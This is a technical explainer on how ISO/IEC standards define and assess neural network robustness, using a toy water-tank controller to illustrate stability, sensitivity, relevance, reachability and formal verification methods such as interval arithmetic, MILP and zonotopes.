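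The developer doesn't need new recordings for this test, because they can calculate the score for any mix of callers from the accuracy for each group, as long as the new male callers speak like the men in the test data. ISO/IEC classes measuring scores on parts of a domain as performance analysis, which it says has a different objective from robustness assessment. Here, the two accuracies are useful for both objectives, so the developer can measure them once and report them under both headings.

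A monitoring detector that examines one recording at a time and flags those from outside the domain will miss the changed mix of speakers, because no single recording is unusual. Detecting the change requires counting the speakers in each group over weeks of use.

### Attacks inside the domain

The draft places adversarial robustness under in-domain robustness. One objection is that when an attacker shifts every pixel value in a picture by 2, each in a calculated direction, the result is a picture that a camera would practically never produce. Wang and colleagues describe both adversarial and corrupted inputs as unlikely or outside the training distribution, which would put attacks under OOD robustness.

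If a domain is only a set of inputs, it makes sense for the draft to count the altered picture as inside the domain, because the picture has the same subject, size and brightness as the original and so meets every attribute. But the speaker mix counts as OOD only if a domain also includes how often each kind of input occurs. The draft therefore uses "domain" in one sense for attacks and in another for speakers.

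Well-chosen attributes can determine whether a particular input belongs to the domain. Under the face-capture requirements, a picture of a person whose patterned glasses hide 10% of the face is inside the domain. A picture in which a patterned scarf hides half the face is outside it, even if both wearers intend to fool the camera.

Because of this choice, a developer who claims in-domain robustness without qualification also claims robustness to attacks. Recordings from ordinary use contain few or no attacks, so they can't support this claim, and the developer has to create adversarial examples with an attack algorithm. A developer who has tested only with background noise should limit the claim to noise.

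Under the draft's instructions, an assessor measures a performance drop by comparing in-domain data with out-of-domain data. This adds some confusion because the out-of-domain examples include added noise and adversarial inputs, which the draft elsewhere treats as in-domain. An assessor can avoid the problem by calling the two data sets "normal" and "changed".

### Natural and adversarial perturbations

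The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 (2020) sorts perturbations by their origin. According to Wang and colleagues, the specification uses "adversarial robustness" for robustness to deliberate attacks and "corruption robustness" for robustness to noise, worn hardware and shifts in the data. Robustness to rotation and other geometric changes is a subgroup of corruption robustness.

However, the same rotated picture can belong to either category. A loose bracket may tilt the camera, or an attacker may choose an angle that makes the network fail. Suppose a tester rotates each of 100 pictures to 50 angles, and the network fails at exactly one angle for each picture. The network is 98% accurate if the angles occur by chance and are equally likely, but 0% accurate against an attacker who can choose the angle. A developer therefore has to decide whether to average over the angles or search for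 the worst one, and the word "rotation" in a requirement does not specify which.

### Distribution shift

The subclause on in-domain robustness also covers distribution shift. ISO/IEC defines robustness to this shift as a measure of how well a model generalises to data whose distribution differs statistically from that of its training data. This sounds like OOD robustness, whose definition in the same draft includes data that is "distributed differently".

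Distribution shift is a difference between new data and the training data, whereas OOD robustness concerns data that differ from the intended domain. Suppose a developer trains the German recogniser on studio recordings and sells it for telephone calls within Germany. Those calls are within the intended domain but differ from the training data. Calls from Vienna differ from both. ISO/IEC doesn't spell out this distinction, and the draft blurs it by listing "other real-world changes in the deployment environment" as a cause of distribution shift, because that phrase also covers a change in the mix of speakers.

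Studio recordings held back from training are therefore not enough to test the system. They come from the same source as the training data, so they can't show how well the system works on telephone sound. The developer needs recordings of real calls, even to support a claim about the intended domain alone.

### The epsilon-ball

A mathematical proof needs an exact set of changed inputs. The usual choice is every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of the original input $x$. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) gives the general form:

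$$B_p(x, \varepsilon) = \{\, x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

This set is the epsilon-ball around $x$. The network is locally robust at $x$ if it gives the correct label for every $x'$ in the ball. The letter $p$ stands for the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The maximum norm takes the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm combines all the changes:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \|x' - x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

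The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. If every one of a thumbnail's 3,072 values changes by 2, the picture gains a faint haze, the maximum distance is 2, and the Euclidean distance is about 111. If only one value changes, by 111, the picture has one wrong dot and both distances are 111. A claim of robustness "within epsilon" is therefore incomplete without the norm and the scale of the values.

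The ball is easy to state because it needs only an input, a norm and a radius $\varepsilon$. Under the maximum norm, each input value has its own interval, from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$, which a verification tool can use directly. The ball is also a suitable model of an attacker who may change every pixel, but only by amounts too small to see.

### Why the ball fits rain, rotation and accent badly

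In Part 2's rotation example, the picture turns by up to 5 degrees, which moves a point 16 pixels from the centre of a thumbnail by about 1.4 pixels. If a white car stands against a black wall, some pixels along its edge change from 0 to 255. Under the maximum norm, only a ball with $\varepsilon = 255$ contains the rotated picture, and that ball contains every other thumbnail too. No useful network gives them all the same label, so any useful network fails the test, even if it is robust to rotation.

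Whether a change in brightness stays inside a ball depends on its size. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, draw changes of brightness and hue inside the ball and changes of viewpoint outside it. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) lists lighting and colour among the changes that usually produce distances too large for methods based on such a ball. The two papers can both be right, because a 1% increase in brightness moves a pixel value of 150 by 1.5, while a 30% increase moves it by 45.

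No simple formula describes how rain changes an image. Rain puts streaks in the air and drops on the lens, and makes the road reflect headlights. A large enough ball around the original image would contain all the rainy versions of it, but also a vast number of images that have nothing to do with rain.

For speech, the distance can be large even when nobody hears a difference. Delaying a 200-hertz tone by 2.5 milliseconds turns every peak into a trough. An accent changes timing and vowels throughout a sentence, and Austrian German also uses different words. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that these norms make little sense for natural language, and calls finding the right property to verify one of the field's hardest and least discussed problems.

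### Other ways to describe a perturbation

For rotation, the solution is to limit the angle instead of the pixels. If $R_\theta(x)$ is the picture $x$ after a turn of $\theta$ degrees, the set is

$$\{\, R_\theta(x) : -5 \le \theta \le 5 \,\}$$

The perturbation set for rotation contains only rotated versions of the original image. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* adds a layer in front of the network that computes the transformed image, so that existing tools can treat the angle as the input and place a small ball around it.

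Durand and colleagues extend the idea to a moving camera. They describe its movement with three angles and three shifts in position, and calculate limits on each pixel's value as the camera moves. Their method works for mostly flat subjects, such as traffic signs and runway markings. They assume that nothing comes between the camera and the subject, so the method does not cover cases such as a pedestrian stepping behind a parked van.

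For weather, researchers can learn the perturbation set from examples, an approach that *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) develops. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) use a generative model that takes a picture and a short list of numbers, $z$, and produces a changed version. For a street sign in snow, different values of $z$ would give different amounts of snow. The researchers then verify the classifier for every $z$ within a fixed distance of zero, so the ball is defined over a few meaningful numbers instead of thousands of pixel values.

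Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is limited by the quality of the generative model. They point out that a failed proof produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. But this check is possible only when the proof fails. If the generator has never learned to produce wet snow that sticks to half a sign, the proof can succeed, with no counterexample to reveal the omission.

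Perturbations can also occur together in real conditions, and the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 requires developers to evaluate meaningful combinations of them. Ten perturbations already form 45 pairs. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (2024) describes natural perturbations as an open set with a very large variety, and uses a search program to find the chains of up to six perturbations that cause the most errors. The search can't show that it has found every harmful combination.

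The practical way to represent an accent is to collect recordings. In statistical assessment, the ISO/IEC draft allows such data to replace a formal definition of the perturbation. A thousand recordings from Vienna and Graz would then define "Austrian German" for the test. If none of the speakers comes from Vorarlberg, where the dialect is closer to Swiss German, the result does not measure robustness for callers from there.

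## Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

After the parties to a contract agree on a range of input changes, they must still state how the network's output should behave across that range. ISO/IEC describes four properties for this in Part 2 and leaves room for new ones. Stability is whether the output stays the same, and sensitivity is how far it moves. Relevance is how the inputs rank by their influence on the output. Reachability is where a machine can end up when the network controls it.

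Each property has a criterion, the rule that decides whether the property holds. For example, "the label stays the same" is a stability property, and "this picture keeps the label 'car' at every rotation of up to 5 degrees" is a criterion for that property, because an assessor can find it true or false.

| Property | Tasks it suits | What the criterion states |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Decisions, such as classification and identification | The input values, the output values and the stability expected (required) |
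| Sensitivity | Regression, and interpolation between known values | The domain and the thresholds (required) |
| Relevance | Tasks that a person could also do | The domain and the expected ranking, or at least a method for judging it (recommended) |
| Reachability | Control of a machine over many steps | The starting states, the states to reach or avoid, and a model of the environment |

### A network small enough to check by hand

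Suppose a network controls the valves of a water tank. It reads the pressure in the supply pipe, $x_1$, in bar, and the water level, $x_2$, in metres. It has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 - 0.7$$

If $y$ is positive, the label is A and the tank drains. Otherwise the label is B and the tank fills. At a pressure of 1 bar and a level of 0.5 metres, $h_1$ is 1.5, $h_2$ is 0.5 and $y$ is 0.3, so the tank drains.

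As long as $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ are both positive, the two units pass them on unchanged and the pressure cancels out:

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) - 0.7 = 2x_2 - 0.7$$

This shorter formula is exact as long as neither input moves by more than 0.25 from its starting value.

### Stability

ISO/IEC states the four properties in words. In symbols, a classifier is stable around an input $x$ if every changed input $x'$ in a chosen region $R$ gets the same label:

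$$\text{for all } x' \in R:\quad \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

The tank drains whenever $2x_2 - 0.7$ is positive, that is, at any level above 0.35 metres. The level starts at 0.5, so the label stays A if each input changes by less than 0.15. If the level drops by exactly 0.15, $y$ is zero and the label becomes B.

ISO/IEC allows both closed and open questions about stability. The closed question is whether the variation is under a given threshold, which has a yes-or-no answer. In the tank example, the label stays the same for every change of up to 0.1 but not for every change of up to 0.2. The open question is what the largest stable domain is. If both inputs may change by the same amount, the tank's largest stable domain is every change smaller than 0.15.

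The answer to the open question depends on the shape of the region. If the level stays at 0.5 metres and only the pressure varies, the label remains A at any pressure above 0.2 bar. A buyer who reads "stable up to 0.15" needs to know that the figure covers changes to both inputs at once.

A closed question suits an acceptance test, while an open question helps a developer who doesn't yet know what threshold is realistic. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) takes the open approach, looking for the threshold at which each network passes. Because of limitations in the verification tool, the researchers checked one property only around the training points. That falls short of Part 2, where a stability criterion covers a whole domain rather than a subset such as the training data.

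Some methods only partly answer the open question. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, defines a certificate as a radius around an input within which the label can't change. For the tank, $y$ starts 0.3 above the boundary and moves at most twice as far as the inputs, so a certificate of $0.3 / 2 = 0.15$ is valid. A certificate of 0.05 would also be valid, because the program that issues it doesn't have to return the largest safe radius. A small certificate therefore doesn't prove that a network is fragile.

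A stability criterion should define its domain as a smaller region than the full set of possible inputs, such as the rotations of one picture. A classifier meets the criterion if one particular decision holds for every input in the domain. Over the full set, only a network that always gives the same answer could meet it.

ISO/IEC also advises against using stability properties on chaotic systems. For example, two double pendulums released from almost the same position soon swing differently, so a network that predicts their positions should give different answers for nearly identical inputs. ISO/IEC still allows users to compare networks on such systems by their stability. This exception is hard to defend, because the more stable of two pendulum predictors may well be less accurate.

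### Sensitivity

A sensitivity property usually limits how far the output may move. With $f$ for the numerical output and $\delta$ (delta) for the threshold, it has the form:

$$\text{for all } x' \in R:\quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$$

In the tank network, $y$ changes twice as much as the level, so it changes by at most 0.2 when the inputs change by at most 0.1. The property holds with a threshold of 0.2 and fails with 0.15.

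The formula suits regression because a useful forecast rarely stays exactly the same when its inputs change. With a threshold of 5 megawatts, the electricity forecast's change from 412 to 413 megawatts is small enough to accept.

A sensitivity result can also prove stability. Since $y$ starts at 0.3 and moves by at most 0.2, it stays positive and the label stays A. But a stable label doesn't prove that $y$ changes little. If the level rises from 0.5 to 0.9 metres, the label stays A even though $y$ rises from 0.3 to 1.1.

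ISO/IEC also describes a broader sensitivity analysis, in which the developer measures how much the output varies, identifies which inputs cause the variation, and compares the findings with existing knowledge of the system. A large variation isn't necessarily a fault, since a tank controller, for example, has to respond to changes in the water level.

### Conditions for comparing two networks

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC standard requires the same task, domain and objective for an accurate comparison of stability, sensitivity or relevance. Two suppliers can easily fail to meet these conditions. If one tests its controller at pressures from 0.9 to 1.1 bar and the other at 0.5 to 1.5 bar, the domains differ. If one proves that the label never changes and the other proves that $y$ changes by at most 0.2, the objectives differ. Part 2 has no such list of conditions for reachability, where both networks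 would also need the same model of the environment.

A comparison can meet the conditions and still be meaningless. Suppose a second tank network computes the same $y$ and multiplies it by 10. It gives the same label as the original for every input, so its label is stable under the same changes. But when the inputs change by 0.1, its output changes by up to 2, while the original's changes by up to 0.2. With a sensitivity threshold of 0.5, the original passes and the copy fails, although users of the tank would see no difference between them.

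Regression mostly avoids this problem because the output has a unit, such as megawatts. For classifiers, the parties can compare stability instead, or agree on a common scale for the scores.

### Relevance

A relevance property claims that the inputs' influence on the output follows an order that the developer has set. ISO/IEC leaves the choice of measure open. One measure is how fast the output changes when a single input changes slightly:

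$$r_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| \qquad\qquad \text{property: } r_2(x) > r_1(x)$$

At 1 bar and 0.5 metres, $r_1$ is 0 and $r_2$ is 2, so only the water level has local influence.

An input with no local influence can still change the decision. If the pressure sensor breaks and reads zero, $h_2$ becomes zero, $y$ falls to −0.2 and the tank starts to fill.

Another way to measure influence is to replace each input in turn with zero and record how much the output changes. Replacing the pressure changes $y$ by 0.5, and replacing the level changes it by 1. Both methods rank the level first, but only this one gives the pressure a nonzero influence.

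Even if everyone accepts the numbers as correct, somebody has to decide whether the ranking is a good one. One engineer may argue that only the level should control the drain. Another may answer that high pressure fills the tank faster, so a good controller should take pressure into account.

ISO/IEC acknowledges in Part 2 that relevance, unlike stability and sensitivity, can be debated by the experts who evaluate it, and that two networks with very different rankings can both be acceptable. It recommends agreeing in advance on a way to resolve conflicts, such as a vote, though a vote doesn't show that the majority is right.

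In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC describes the human interpretation as subjective. It also warns that each analysis is valid for only one input and that the explanation can vary widely between inputs. An assessor who generalises from a few pictures therefore amplifies their own bias.

Relevance is still useful because it can reveal a network that gives correct outputs for the wrong reasons. For example, a relevance criterion can check whether the most influential pixels in a picture of a vehicle lie on its wheels. It could also expose a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and may therefore miss a cow on a beach. ISO/IEC recommends relevance for tasks that a human can do, which makes sense because a person has to judge whether the network's reasons are good.

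ISO/IEC recommends, but does not require, that a relevance criterion state the expected results or at least the method for judging them. A supplier can therefore look at the ranking first and explain afterwards why it is acceptable. A buyer can prevent this by writing the expected ranking into the contract. ISO/IEC also suggests turning human judgements into automated tests as far as possible, so that people don't have to repeat them.

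### Reachability

A reachability property covers a sequence in which each output affects the next input, whereas the other three properties compare outputs for separate inputs. ISO/IEC gives the example of a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network receives the state, which consists of the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and outputs a manoeuvre. A model of the environment then calculates the state a moment later, which becomes the network's next input.

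With $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $E$ for the environment model, $S_0$ for the starting states and $F$ for the collision states, the requirement is:

$$s_{t+1} = E\big(s_t, f(s_t)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{for all } s_0 \in S_0 \text{ and all } t:\quad s_t \notin F$$

A reachability property can also name goal states that the system must reach, such as a landing pad.

The properties that researchers proved for the ACAS Xu prototypes each concern a single piece of advice, so checking them can miss a collision that results from a sequence of advice. When another aircraft is straight ahead, "turn left" and "turn right" may both be good advice, but a pilot who receives them alternately keeps flying towards it. Checking a reachability property tests directly whether the aircraft collide.

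The tank shows how a proof can work. Suppose the pressure stays at 1 bar, each step raises or lowers the water by 0.1 metres, and the tank overflows at 0.6 metres. The water can start at any level from 0.25 to 0.5 metres. If the level is above 0.35, the tank drains, and after one step the level is between 0.25 and 0.4. If it is at or below 0.35, the tank fills, and after one step the level is between 0.35 and 0.45. The level therefore always stays within the original range, so the tank never overflows.

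Yet the network isn't very stable within that range. At 0.36 metres, a drop of 0.01 metres changes the label. This is harmless because both filling and draining for one step are safe at that level. A network can therefore fail a strict stability test and still keep the whole system safe.

The result depends on the environment model as well as the network. If each filling step adds 0.3 metres instead of 0.1, the level goes from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.6 metres, and the tank overflows. Similarly, a proof for aircraft that assumes the other pilot flies straight doesn't apply if that pilot turns.

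When the environment is random, the criterion expresses a probability. Suppose a filling step adds 0.1 metres in 99% of cases and 0.3 metres in 1%. Starting from 0.5 metres, the tank alternates between 0.4 and 0.3 and fills 49 times in the first 100 steps. The chance of at least one overflow is $1 - 0.99^{49}$, about 39%. The criterion needs a time limit as well as a maximum probability, because the chance of an overflow grows with each filling step.

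### When the output ought to change

A network's output can be stable around an input and still be wrong. Suppose the correct rule is to drain the tank only above 0.45 metres, but the network drains it at 0.4 metres and still does so after any input change smaller than 0.05 metres.

Requiring more stability can force a network to make mistakes. A buyer might require that the label at 0.5 metres stay the same for every change of up to 0.1 metres. Any network that meets this requirement and labels 0.5 metres correctly must also drain the tank at 0.42 metres, where draining is incorrect.

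Excessive invariance is a fault in which a model's output stays the same although the right answer has changed. It can also occur with text. Removing "no" from "no allergy to penicillin" reverses the meaning, so a medical system that ignores every one-word change would be dangerous. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) is about the conflict between avoiding this fault and avoiding excessive sensitivity to small changes.

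Whether the output should change depends on what caused the new input. If the water level falls from 0.5 to 0.42 metres, the tank should fill, but if the level stays at 0.5 and a faulty sensor reads 0.42, the tank should drain. The network receives the number 0.42 in both cases and can't distinguish them without more information. A requirement for this tank must therefore specify whether a change of 0.08 represents a sensor error or a different water level.

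The drafting history of Part 2 shows how easy it is to confuse the two. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2022) stated that environmental variations such as weather are typically not expected to change the network's output. That holds for a network that recognises road signs, but a network that sets a car's speed should slow it down in fog. The published text replaces "output" with "robustness", which no longer rules out slowing down but leaves unspecified what the network should do.

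The Part 3 draft includes a test in which the output is supposed to change. When a tester adds a positive phrase to a text, a program that rates the text's mood should become more confident that the mood is positive, or at least not lose more confidence than a threshold allows. A test that limited changes in both directions could fail a program for reacting correctly.

### What to compare the new output with

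*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) found that researchers were using different definitions of a successful attack. Each definition compares the network's label for the changed input with something different. The table applies these definitions to the tank, where the correct rule is to drain only above 0.45 metres. The last two columns give the smallest input change that counts as a successful attack.

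| Definition | Compares the new label with | From 0.5 m | From 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | The network's label for the original input | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Corrupted instance | The correct label for the original input | 0.15 | 0 |
| Error region | The correct label for the changed input | 0.05 | 0 |

At 0.4 metres, the network is already wrong, and it is robust to any degree only under the prediction-change definition. At 0.5 metres, the error-region definition is the strictest because it includes the levels between 0.35 and 0.45 metres at which the tank should fill but drains.

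Diochnos and colleagues define robustness as the average of these distances over all inputs. For the error-region definition, the formula is:

$$\text{robustness} = \mathop{\mathbf{E}}_{x}\Big[\inf\{\, r : \text{some } x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } x \text{ has } \text{label}(x') \ne \text{truth}(x') \,\}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{E}$ means the average, and "inf" means the smallest distance that meets the condition. If the two inputs in the table were the only ones and equally common, the network's robustness would be 0.1, 0.075 or 0.025, depending on the definition.

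The prediction-change and error-region definitions agree if the network is right about the original input and the correct answer is the same for all nearby inputs. The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if just the second assumption holds. Both assumptions are reasonable for a correctly labelled photograph with changes too faint to see, but they fail for the tank, where a few centimetres of water can change the right answer.

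The researchers also compared the definitions on simple rules that approve a case if every condition on a list holds, and found that the results sometimes differed significantly. Suppose the correct rule has 10 conditions, the learned rule has those 10 plus 10 unnecessary ones, and each condition holds half the time. An attacker usually has to change about 10 conditions to make the learned rule approve a case, but only about 5 to create a case that the correct rule approves and the learned rule rejects.

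They recommend the error-region definition because it guarantees that the network has made a mistake. However, a tester who uses it must know the correct answer for every changed input, whereas detecting a prediction change requires no correct answers. The corrupted-instance definition fits the faulty water sensor better, because the right action depends on the real water level, not the reading.

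Some thresholds are impossible for any classifier to meet. This has been proved for inputs made of random, equally likely yes-or-no values. If a classifier takes 10,000 such values as input and has a 1% error rate, an attacker who may change about 117 of the values can raise the error rate to 50%. The proof doesn't cover photographs or speech, whose values aren't random in this way.

### How strict the formula is

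Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four definitions over the same epsilon-ball:

- Classification robustness requires the correct class to have the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness requires the correct class's score to exceed a fixed value, such as 0.52.
- Standard robustness requires the output to move by no more than $\delta$, which matches the formula for sensitivity above.
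- Lipschitz robustness requires the output to move by no more than $L$ times the distance that the input moves.

Near the starting point, the tank network satisfies the Lipschitz condition with $L = 2$. For inputs that move by at most 0.1, this implies standard robustness with $\delta = 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. Standard robustness doesn't imply the Lipschitz condition with the same $L$. If another network's output jumps by 0.2 when an input moves by 0.001, and stays flat everywhere else, the output still changes by no more than 0.2, but $L$ would have to be at least 200.

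Strong classification robustness guarantees the right label only if the fixed minimum probability for the correct class is above one half. With a minimum of 0.4, the correct class could have a probability of 0.41 and lose to another class with 0.59.

The researchers trained small two-layer networks on pictures of clothing and used a verification tool to measure the share of test images for which each definition held.

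| Training method | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| For standard robustness | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| For Lipschitz robustness | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |

The network in the last row is robust on every image, on about a third of them or on none, depending on the definition. It can satisfy standard robustness but fail classification robustness if it mislabels the original image, or if its scores move only slightly but enough to change the label. The gap was even wider on pictures of traffic signs, at 97% for standard robustness and 4.5% for classification robustness.

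Any network built from units like those in the tank example satisfies the Lipschitz condition for a large enough $L$. A result of 0% therefore means that the networks failed for the $L$ the researchers chose.

Casadio and colleagues argue for comparing the new output with the network's own original output instead of the correct answer. Wrong answers then don't count as a lack of robustness, and developers can measure accuracy separately. Diochnos and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Measuring the two separately helps to find out what is wrong with a network, but a buyer who relies only on the robustness figure could end up with a stable network that gives wrong answers.

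A small change to a formula can also reverse its effect. Lipschitz robustness implies that the output can change by at most $L$ times $\varepsilon$, but in the gliding-drone study the limit is $L$ divided by $\varepsilon$, both in the text and in the code. With $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives a limit of 200 instead of 0.02, and the limit gets looser as the permitted input change gets smaller.

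### Where the vocabulary is unsteady

Part 2 defines stability as the "extent" to which the output remains the same, while the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 defines it as the "ability" to produce invariant output under specified perturbations. A radius of 0.15 can express the tank controller's degree of stability under the Part 2 definition, whereas under the draft's definition the controller is stable for changes of 0.1 but not for changes of 0.2. The draft's definition also fits regression badly, because a forecast that moves by one megawatt is no longer invariant.

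Part 2's treatment of sensitivity is worse because it contradicts itself. It defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, but the note below the definition states that a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". A second copy of the published standard has the same wording.

An editor probably caused this error by reusing a phrase from the note on stability, which correctly says that a more stable network is "less likely" to change its output when the changes are noise. The note on sensitivity should say "more likely". The 2022 draft suggests this explanation because ISO/IEC described stability there as not responding to noise and sensitivity as responding to informative changes. The rest of Part 2 follows the definition, so readers can safely ignore the note on sensitivity.

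The Part 3 draft describes sensitivity differently, as the ability to produce outputs "within a certain neighborhood", or as the variation of the model's confidence. Under the first description, a network with good sensitivity has an output that changes little, but in Part 2 that network has low sensitivity. "High sensitivity" in a report could therefore be praise or criticism, so an assessor should give the formula and the number instead.

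An editing slip probably also explains why the entry for "model checking" in Part 2 reads like a definition of "model". In the 2022 draft, the defined term was "model", followed by "model checking" in angle brackets to show the field the definition applied to. The published entry omits the word "model" but keeps the name of the field. The second copy again matches.

The two parts also differ on relevance. In Part 2 it is a ranking of the inputs, which a program can calculate. In the Part 3 draft it concerns whether an output is acceptable given how the inputs influenced it, which a person has to judge. ISO/IEC acknowledges in a note to the draft that its concepts are only partly aligned with those in Part 2, and attributes the differences to the needs of statistical methods. Those needs may justify the different view of relevance, but they don't explain why "sensitivity" changes direction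 between two parts of the same series.

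## Proving robustness with formal methods

A tester can try the tank controller at a thousand pressures between 0.9 and 1.1 bar and still miss one at which the label changes. A formal method covers every pressure in that range because it analyzes the network's formula instead of sample inputs. In Part 2, ISO/IEC therefore distinguishes demonstrating robustness, which is possible with statistics, from proving it, which requires formal analysis.

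### From a network to a question

Proving robustness with formal methods takes three steps. The first is to write a model that captures every possible behaviour of the system. This is easier for a neural network than for most software, because the weights and the rule for each unit already form a complete mathematical description. The tank controller's model, for example, is its three equations.

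Second, somebody states the requirement in mathematical form. For changes of up to 0.1 around 1 bar and 0.5 metres, it reads:

$$\text{for all } x_1 \in [0.9,\,1.1],\; x_2 \in [0.4,\,0.6]:\quad y > 0$$

Tools usually test the opposite statement by searching those ranges for a pressure and a level that make $y$ zero or negative. If no such input exists, the requirement holds. The log shows "unsat" (unsatisfiable) for a proof and "sat" for a failure, which a buyer could easily read the wrong way round.

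The file format in which requirements are written limits what a user can state. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which research teams run their tools on the same networks. The older version of the contest's format could not express sines or cosines, so a team that wanted to check predictions for a power grid had to build part of the requirement into the network itself. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can also express requirements on several networks, or on one network run on two inputs.

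Third, a program applies a formal method to the model and the requirement. It returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

### Interval arithmetic on the tank controller

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with a range. With changes of up to 0.1, the sum of pressure and level lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and their difference lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so the two hidden units pass them on unchanged:

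$$h_1 \in [1.3,\,1.7] \qquad\qquad h_2 \in [0.3,\,0.7]$$

For the lowest possible $y$, the method subtracts the largest $h_2$ from the smallest $h_1$. For the highest, it does the reverse:

$$y \in [\,1.3-0.7-0.7,\;\; 1.7-0.3-0.7\,] = [-0.1,\,0.7]$$

This range contains negative values, so the method can't prove that the label stays A. It hasn't found an input with label B either, so the result is inconclusive. The property is nevertheless true, because the exact formula $2x_2 - 0.7$ only gives values from 0.1 to 0.5, which are all positive.

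The method loses precision because it treats the pressure readings in the two units as independent, although both come from the same sensor. The output could reach −0.1 only if the pressure were 0.9 bar in the first unit and 1.1 bar in the second at the same moment. If $r$ is the largest permitted change, the computed lower end is $0.3 - 4r$, while the true one is $0.3 - 2r$. Intervals therefore prove stability only for changes below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

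| Largest change | Computed range of $y$ | True range of $y$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Proof |
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Inconclusive, though the property holds |
| 0.2 | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.7 | Inconclusive, and the property fails |

In the last row, someone has to find the failure with another method. At 1 bar and 0.3 metres, $h_1$ is 1.3, $h_2$ is 0.7 and $y$ is −0.1, so the tank fills instead of draining. This input is a counterexample that anyone can check by hand.

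A contract should state how to count inconclusive results. If it requires a proof for 90% of the test pictures, every inconclusive result counts against the supplier. If it only requires that the tool find no counterexample, a supplier can pass by using a weak tool.

### Soundness and completeness

A method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as the second row of the table shows.

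A search for failures can find genuine counterexamples but can't prove that none exist. SobolBox, one of the tools in the 2026 contest, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property is proved if the extremes it finds satisfy it. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". On networks that generate pictures of vehicles, the organisers marked two of its 21 answers as wrong.

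A complete tool is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, which no user has. If it stops after 100 seconds without an answer, the user learns no more than from an incomplete tool that fails to reach one.

### Solvers

A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. Many solvers accept only linear conditions, in which variables are multiplied by constants and added, and the rule $h = \max(0, z)$ isn't linear. Engineers get around this by adding a yes/no variable $a$ for each unit, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". If $z$ lies between a negative lower bound $l$ and a positive upper bound $u$, four linear conditions reproduce the rule exactly:

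$$h \ge 0 \qquad h \ge z \qquad h \le u\,a \qquad h \le z - l\,(1-a) \qquad\quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

When $a = 1$, the second and fourth conditions force $h$ to equal $z$, and when $a = 0$, the first and third force $h$ to be zero. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers and the rest need not be.

Both units of the tank controller stay on for changes of up to 0.1. This leaves the solver with two contradictory conditions, $2x_2 - 0.7 \le 0$ and $x_2 \ge 0.4$, so no counterexample exists and the property holds. For changes of up to 0.2, the second condition becomes $x_2 \ge 0.3$, and the solver returns a counterexample such as 1 bar and 0.3 metres.

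The yes/no variables make large networks hard to verify. Three uncertain units have 8 combinations of on and off, and 300 have about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A solver avoids trying most of them because a single contradiction can rule out a huge number at once. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical statements with arithmetic, also use contradictions this way.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. One of the contest's benchmarks rewrites existing networks so that more units could be either on or off, which makes the same property harder to prove even though every output stays the same.

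### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it. Intervals are the crudest version. A zonotope, a more precise one, records where each uncertainty comes from. For the tank, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be unknown numbers between −1 and 1 for the changes in pressure and level:

$$h_1 = 1.5 + 0.1e_1 + 0.1e_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.5 + 0.1e_1 - 0.1e_2 \qquad y = 0.3 + 0.2e_2$$

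The pressure term cancels and $y$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, which is the true range. The calculation takes hardly more work than one with intervals.

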